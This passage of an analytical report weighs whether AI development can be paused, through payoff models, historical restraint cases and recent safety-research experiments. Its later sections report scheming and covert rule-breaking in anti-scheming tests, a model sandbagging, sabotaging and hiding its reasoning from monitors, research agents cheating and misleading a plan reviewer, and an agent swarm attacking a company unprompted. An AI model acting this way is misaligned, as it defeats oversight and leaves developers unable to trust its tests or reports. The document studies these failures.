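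Stopping becomes the better choice if nobody can build the technology safely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 2% with a careful winner and 1% with a careless one. Staying in the race then raises the chance of a good outcome by only 0.3 percentage points, and stopping would do more good if it gained just a little useful time or made a law slightly more likely. This is why people who agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals can still disagree about whether it should exist.

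A company can also slow down without leaving. Suppose a pause raises the careful company's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 84%, because it uses the time to improve its safeguards. Even if no rival responds, the pause helps as long as the company's chance of winning stays above 25%. At 25%, the overall chance of a good outcome is again 66% (0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 60%). If the pause also led rivals to take more care, and raised their chance of a good outcome from 60% to 62%, the overall chance at that point would be 67.5%. Rivals' behavior after the pauses of 2026 is better evidence about the size of these effects than any of the models.

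## Historical cases in which a technology was slowed or withheld

In each of four attempts to restrain a technology since 1939, somebody refused to join or later broke the rules, but most of the attempts still achieved something. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany, biologists suspended experiments that mixed the genes of different species, governments banned biological weapons, and scientists agreed not to create babies with edited genes. These cases are a good test of the claim, often made by people who think AI can't be held back, that nobody has ever managed to restrain a useful technology.

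### Keeping fission research secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart's history based on letters, telegrams and interviews, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected that action would seem "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

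In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction was possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could test this. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. Weart describes a vaguer letter, which said a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

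Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy, but on 19 March he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Over the next three weeks Szilard's friends won over a rival laboratory in Washington, the journal's editor, two prominent British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. They cabled Paris on 31 March, proposing that journals receive papers, to establish who had made a discovery first, but delay printing them.

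Joliot's team refused because they thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They also feared losing funding for their work on nuclear power, and they thought, because of an inaccurate news release, that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

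A second attempt to withhold fission research, in the spring of 1940, was more successful. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to withhold the finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing what Turner did not realise was the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. The US government declined to impose censorship, so Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors himself. Within weeks his committee was checking American papers on fission before publication. The Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and still nominally in effect in June 1945.

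The effect of this secrecy is uncertain. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studies how people have handled dangerous technologies, was more cautious. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

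Ord (2022) gives further grounds for doubt in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Soviet scientists published work on graphite and heavy water, and Americans published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The countries that would have gained most from these papers apparently did not notice them. Secrecy itself also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed in 1940 that the names of leading American physicists were disappearing from the journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

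In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support American research, so Szilard was not trying to stop the bomb altogether. His campaign is therefore evidence about denying a technology to one rival for a few years, which is easier than persuading everyone to do without it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) begins its account with Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In June 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could make people ill, and Berg postponed the work.

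Later events partly fit the replacement argument. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in an experiment that cloned animal DNA in bacteria. The experiment did not involve Mertz's tumour virus, so her restraint did postpone the work that worried Pollack. But her restraint did not stop others from developing the technique, and the patents on it went to Cohen and Boyer.

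Collective restraint worked better. That same summer, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg assembled a committee, which published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 calling for a moratorium until an international meeting could assess the hazards. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

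About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of protection. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. For some others, researchers had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

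Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The guidelines allowed for changes as researchers learned more, and within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. According to the Library, the moratorium slowed progress only briefly and helped calm public fears.

Yi's history is less flattering. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the later race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology in those years. He also describes critics who thought Asilomar was too narrow because scientists discussed technical hazards among themselves and left out wider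 social questions.

The two accounts mostly describe different periods. Scientists kept to a short moratorium while the field was small and had no products to sell, and some broke the rules once there was money to be made. The feared danger turned out to be small, so the case doesn't show whether scientists would have held back for a decade if it had been large.

### A treaty that one side broke in secret

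President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It included no inspection system.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

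This is the clearest failure among the four cases. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay by a research group Grace co-founded, cites it as the best example of a government secretly doing what others consider unethical. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too, until he saw their abandoned facilities in 1991. Inspections might therefore have exposed the Soviet cheating and also removed one motive for it.

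The treaty still had some value. The United States destroyed its stocks, and most countries that joined never built any. American restraint did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its most powerful technology would take a much greater risk.

### Editing the human germline

Biologists call changing an embryo's DNA "germline editing" because the resulting person's descendants inherit the changes. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers introduced the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In January 2015 a group of scientists met in Napa, California, and two months later they publicly discouraged any attempt to create a child this way. That December an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

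This statement did not bind individual scientists, and nobody inspected fertility clinics. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third such child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

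Restraint therefore lasted almost three years before the first known breach, and no rush of imitators followed. Over the next few years, laboratory studies found that CRISPR could delete long stretches of DNA from human embryos, and sometimes whole chromosomes. If clinics had moved quickly after 2015, they would have exposed many more children to these dangers.

### How long it took to act

| | Fission secrecy | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Germline editing |
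|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Refugee physicists, then journal editors | Biologists, then the NIH | Governments | Scientists, then governments |
| Speed of the field | Four months from discovery to a secret German project; six and a half years to a bomb | Two years from Mertz's plan to cloned animal DNA | Decades of state programmes, with new genetic methods from the 1970s | Six years from CRISPR to the first births |
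| Who had to agree | A few laboratories in four or five countries | Laboratories worldwide, many with the same funder | Every state able to build the weapons | Any clinic with the right skills |
| Could others check? | Editors saw papers, but could not stop leaks or spies | Partly, through grants and publications | No | Hardly |
| Time from alarm to action | About 17 months to full American censorship | About 12 months to a moratorium, 3 years to guidelines | More than 5 years from Nixon's decision to a treaty in force | 2 months to a public appeal, 11 to an international statement |
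| How long restraint lasted | About three weeks at first, then for the rest of the war | 7 months, followed by rules that scientists later relaxed | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union never complied | Almost 3 years until the first known breach |
| What it gained | Possibly a slower German programme | Safer methods and public trust | Destroyed American stocks and a lasting norm | Few affected children and time to discover hazards |

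Most of the delay came from persuading people that they needed to act. Szilard's circle recruited many of the nuclear physicists in America and Britain in three weeks, and Breit's committee took only a few more weeks to control publication. Both were quick because a handful of journals printed nearly all the important papers. The NIH had similar influence over American biologists through its grants. No comparable body backed the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and no leading developer complied.

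The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in the 12 months it took to agree on the DNA moratorium, and nineteenfold in the 17 months before full censorship of fission research. People who wait for an alarming event before they start negotiating may therefore reach an agreement designed for systems that are already out of date. They could save much of that time by settling in advance what would trigger a pause and who would enforce it.

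Ord takes the Soviet spies, who probably brought forward their country's bomb by one or two years, as a warning that an AI developer's lead may not last. He estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where Americans designed the bomb, important ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years. He therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside work on capabilities, rather than wait until a developer has built up a lead to use for safety.

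His dates also show that rivals need more than ideas to build the same technology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and Britain, France and China followed in 1952, 1960 and 1964.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint in developing technology is ordinary. She noticed that people worried about AI dismissed slowing it down as hopeless, but treated enormous obstacles in technical alignment as a reason to work harder. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

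Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Her most useful point for the futility claim is her suspicion that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. Even one or two extra years would allow more safety research, and political relations or public opinion might change in that time. She recalls how quickly people changed their minds in February 2020, as evidence about covid accumulated.

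Coordination does not require a world treaty either. Grace observes that hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone would gain from it. People would likewise have little reason to build AI if it were almost certain to kill them. She illustrates less extreme cases with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a chance *D* of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other.

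When the rival holds back, building is worth

10(1 − *D*) − 10*D* − 1 = 9 − 20*D*,

which is positive only if *D* is below 45%. When the rival builds, a player who stays out loses 10 either way, while one who also builds loses 10*D* + 1 on average, so joining is better unless *D* is above 90%. Between those values each player should do whatever the other does. Grace works through the case of 50% and says that the payoffs are made up. With these payoffs, a player who put the risk at 20% would build whatever the other did.

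AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has since looked for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three such cases in detail and lists others that AI Impacts has not yet investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons and nanotechnology.

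| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for covid |

These figures are very rough. For covid trials, the group's own essay gives only "billions or trillions of dollars" and many thousands of lives. Its explanation of how restraint works is more useful. Companies rarely break a rule when doing so would ruin their reputation as well as bring a fine. Regulators are cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Restraint can also reinforce itself, since engineers who build few nuclear plants do not learn to build them cheaply.

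Restraint can also end quickly. For decades climate scientists discouraged research on geoengineering. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

Some of this restraint was probably a mistake. The AI Impacts essay calls public support for present nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken, and a faster covid vaccine would have saved many lives. The essay's cases are evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, though they sometimes hold back the wrong one.

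### Why AI may be harder to hold back

AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its collection cannot show how often restraint succeeds. One sound case is still enough to refute the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Estimating the chance of restraining AI would also require counting the attempts that failed and the dangerous technologies that nobody tried to stop.

There is also some doubt about how tempting these technologies were, which AI Impacts considers the main weakness of its evidence. Delivering a covid vaccine two months sooner would have been very valuable to society but might have earned its manufacturer little more. AI developers expect to keep much more of what their products are worth. The DNA case suggests that this difference matters, since the rules held best before there was a market. AI companies already have large revenues and investors to satisfy,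 so a moratorium on AI would begin under commercial pressures that Berg's colleagues hardly faced in 1974.

Dangerous AI development is also harder to recognise from outside. Inspectors can identify a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A single breach could also do more harm, because one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, which the birth of three gene-edited children did not. If so, restraint that is 95% effective could greatly reduce the harm from gene editing but only postpone an AI catastrophe.

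Ord also notes that five countries pursued the bomb as a weapon during a world war, whereas AI today comes mostly from companies in peacetime. This could make a race less desperate, but it also makes secrets harder to keep. He thinks the bomb's history is similar enough to offer useful warnings, but too different to serve as a detailed guide.

None of the four cases involved a technology that could do much of the research needed to improve itself. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost of the American bomb project, and most of the rest went on factories and labour, which better ideas could not replace. AI also depends on factories and power stations, but AI systems that design better algorithms could speed up progress using existing computers.

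If AI research moved twice as fast, a 12-month negotiation like the one before the recombinant DNA moratorium would allow twice as much progress before anyone acted. Each month of a pause would also delay twice as much progress. The benefit of that month would depend on what safety researchers could achieve in it.

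## Experiments on whether safety work pays off within months

Safety researchers have several times made large, measurable improvements to AI models' behavior within months, and sometimes within days. This is evidence against the claim that too little time remains for safety work to matter. It is weaker evidence about the systems people fear most, because the experiments used less capable models and targeted failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

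### Training models not to scheme

An AI system schemes if it secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes an attempt to train this behaviour out of models. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short list of principles against deception before acting, then tested the models in more than 180 settings unlike those used in training. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

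The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI had released both models five months earlier.

Some of this improvement may exist only in tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the drop.

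The remaining 0.4% matters too, because the few cases in which a model fails are more informative for a safety claim than the many in which it behaves well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that capability researchers have to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things.

### Letting AI agents do the research

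AI agents can now carry out some alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, and the score is the share of the stronger model's potential improvement that the training achieves:

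(strong model after training − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher).

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. But if the researchers cost $150 an hour, their week cost almost as much as the agents' work, and the agents scored about four times as high.

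The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another helped with mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly, but it also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

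A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of failure. It tested ten, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received a score and shared the result with the other agents.

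On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that achieved 80% on two tests and 0% on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged the agents from neglecting any test. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

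The best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did well in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

### Why the human comparison is not direct

The human figure came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents did better on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

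Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The unseen test makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole gain, but the comparison is still unfair to the researchers.

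The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none of them both improved the score and preserved the model's capabilities. A researcher who had watched the first attempt fail might have fixed a simple mistake. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply than that they are better researchers than people. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

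The same study includes a small trial in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, which matters more for recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, while published methods have used hundreds of thousands.

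That trial is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, two points is less than two months of progress. The same kind of audit both guided the search and produced the final score. Nobody has yet shown that such a gain survives long further training on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues list this among the things they did not test.

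The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score, though a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The monitoring worked in this case, but the agents were not trying hard to evade it.

### Models that are harder to check

All these results depend on measuring how a model behaves, which is harder when the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers have begun to design around this problem. When Chen and colleagues ran their agents on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model better at noticing tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because the researchers think hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible.

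Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage without the monitors noticing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

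OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade the monitors. It also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, since a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But if the system that raised the flags relied on the model's written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

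Future models' reasoning could be even harder to follow. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which repeatedly passes information through the same parts of the network. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

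The loss of readable reasoning is a serious setback for safety research, but it is weak evidence that responsible development is futile. The readability of a model's reasoning depends partly on the design its developer chooses, so a rule or an agreement could preserve it. A developer that gave up readable reasoning for a more efficient model would make its own safety work harder.

Problems also persist outside tests. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

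### The same model without a score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work without an automatic score. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

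The authors gave the two agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never started again with a better approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

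The agents may have been partly able to tell good work from bad. The team's reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it buried the decisive ones among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the experiment could not show whether this reviewer would recognise a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some project leaders were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, so the result does not depend on one model. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most correctly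 expected the agents to fail, but nearly all wrongly expected them to fail at the engineering too.

Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that reduced all ten alignment failures. It found methods that worked when it had a score to improve and could try again about every half hour, but it produced papers that experts rejected when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results fit a pattern that other researchers have described. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that easy checking helps after training too, because a model can keep working on an easily checked task until it succeeds.

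### Whether safety research can keep up

The rejected papers are evidence against rapid automation of capability research as well as safety research. If agents lack the judgement that all open-ended research needs, progress towards dangerous AI may be slower too. It would be worrying if developers could make models more capable mainly by improving scores, but needed judgement to make them safe. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

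The dispute is easier to state with a simple model. Suppose *C* years of capability research, at the pace before AI began to help, remain before AI becomes dangerous. AI then makes capability research *k* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast. The calendar time left is *C*/*k*, and in that time researchers complete

*s* × *C*/*k* = *C* × (*s*/*k*)

years' worth of safety work, measured at the old pace. If making AI safe needs *W* years of such work, they finish in time when

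*s*/*k* > *W*/*C*.

So the ratio of the two speed-ups matters more than the number of calendar years. In the table's invented example, 8 years of capability research remain and safety work needs 6, so the ratio of the safety speed-up to the capability speed-up has to be above 0.75 for the safety work to finish first.

| Case | Capability speed-up | Safety speed-up | Calendar time left | Safety work done |
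|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1 | 8 years | 8 years' worth |
| AI helps both equally | 4 | 4 | 2 years | 8 years' worth |
| AI helps capabilities more | 4 | 2 | 2 years | 4 years' worth |
| The same, but developers halve the pace of capability research | 2 | 2 | 4 years | 8 years' worth |

When AI helps both equally, the time left shrinks from eight years to two, but safety researchers still finish. The third case has the same deadline, but because they get less help, they complete only four years' worth of work and don't finish. That work may still reduce the risk, unless unfinished safety work is useless.

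Nobody has good figures for both speed-ups. METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, but there is no similar estimate for safety research. One can't be drawn from the experiments with automated researchers, because they covered only problems chosen because they are easy to score.

### The work that resists acceleration

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why safety research may lag behind capability research. In capability research, a team can train a model, test it and adjust the training, and the test measures roughly what the team wants. In alignment research, nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker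 models, and judge what the results mean for the real case.

Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult. Suppose a developer runs five tests, and each has a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they share a weakness, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested each time, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Researchers have to judge which figure is closer to the truth, and no automatic score can confirm their answer.

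People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and agents built from the same model may share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments expose an error, but in alignment, people might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system. A large volume of plausible but wrong research could then make people more confident without making them safer.

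Other safety work is harder to speed up because the experiments take a long time. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI systems may hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

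A few slow tasks can hold back a whole field. Suppose AI makes 70% of safety work ten times as fast but cannot speed up the other 30%. The overall speed-up is

1/(0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7,

and it could never exceed 3.3, however fast the rest became. If only 10% of capability work resisted acceleration, the corresponding figure would be about 5.3. The ratio of the two speed-ups would then be about one half, too low in the example above.

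There are reasons to expect a better ratio. Feedback in capability research is also slow and uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a researcher's surprise at how much AI could speed up their own work, which was more conceptual than most safety research. The researcher expects larger gains elsewhere in the field, though this is one person's impression. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents for work that is hard to score.

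Amodei argues that extra time for safety research is more useful now than it was in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study the problems directly. The anti-scheming study supports his argument, since it could only be done on models that sometimes schemed.

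### How productive safety research would have to be

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what extra time would achieve at different levels of research productivity. He asks whether a regulator could keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month while delaying AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used all of a developer's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the full permitted delay.

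Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months. He fitted his productivity figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

In the anti-scheming experiment, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. That is five halvings, almost as many as Gan's scenario requires. If the risk of catastrophe fell as easily as the rate of covert actions in tests, a year's delay would be ample. But o3 was far less capable than the systems in his scenario, and it may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

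Gan also finds that the order of the work matters. A developer could stop capability research, put all its computing power into safety for several months, and then resume its original path. Its computing power would keep growing in the meantime, so it could follow that path with a smaller share of its chips and leave more for safety. The productivity of safety research that this plan requires is at most 21% above the minimum for any plan. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with his assumed productivity. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, with the entire loss in the first two years.

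## What companies did when caution was costly

Developers can create extra time for safety research only by giving something up. Until 2026, the frontier developers mostly promised to show restraint later, which required them to give up little. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training or kept finished models off the market. Most of these interruptions lasted weeks, and outsiders could check very few of them.

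### Promises made in advance

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training its first Claude chatbot. Amodei feared that releasing it would start a race, so the company held it back for more safety testing. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI set off the race anyway by launching ChatGPT about three months later, and that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The replacement argument fits this case fairly well, since one small company's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most.

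In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company that July. The letter asked companies to make a large sacrifice immediately, whatever their tests showed, and gave them no way to make sure that the others stopped too. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, but no such agreement followed.

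Developers instead adopted conditional commitments. A company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one, the company must not go further until it has strong enough safeguards. A company that thinks the danger is remote can promise this as readily as one that thinks it is close, because it expects the promise to restrict it only if the danger appears.

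Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar ones. This is some evidence for Amodei's claim that rivals copy good practice, although copying a promise takes little effort.

Each policy applied only to the company that wrote it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme for the whole industry. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the related work and notify the other developers, who would pause too. They would all resume once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure would enforce the scheme.

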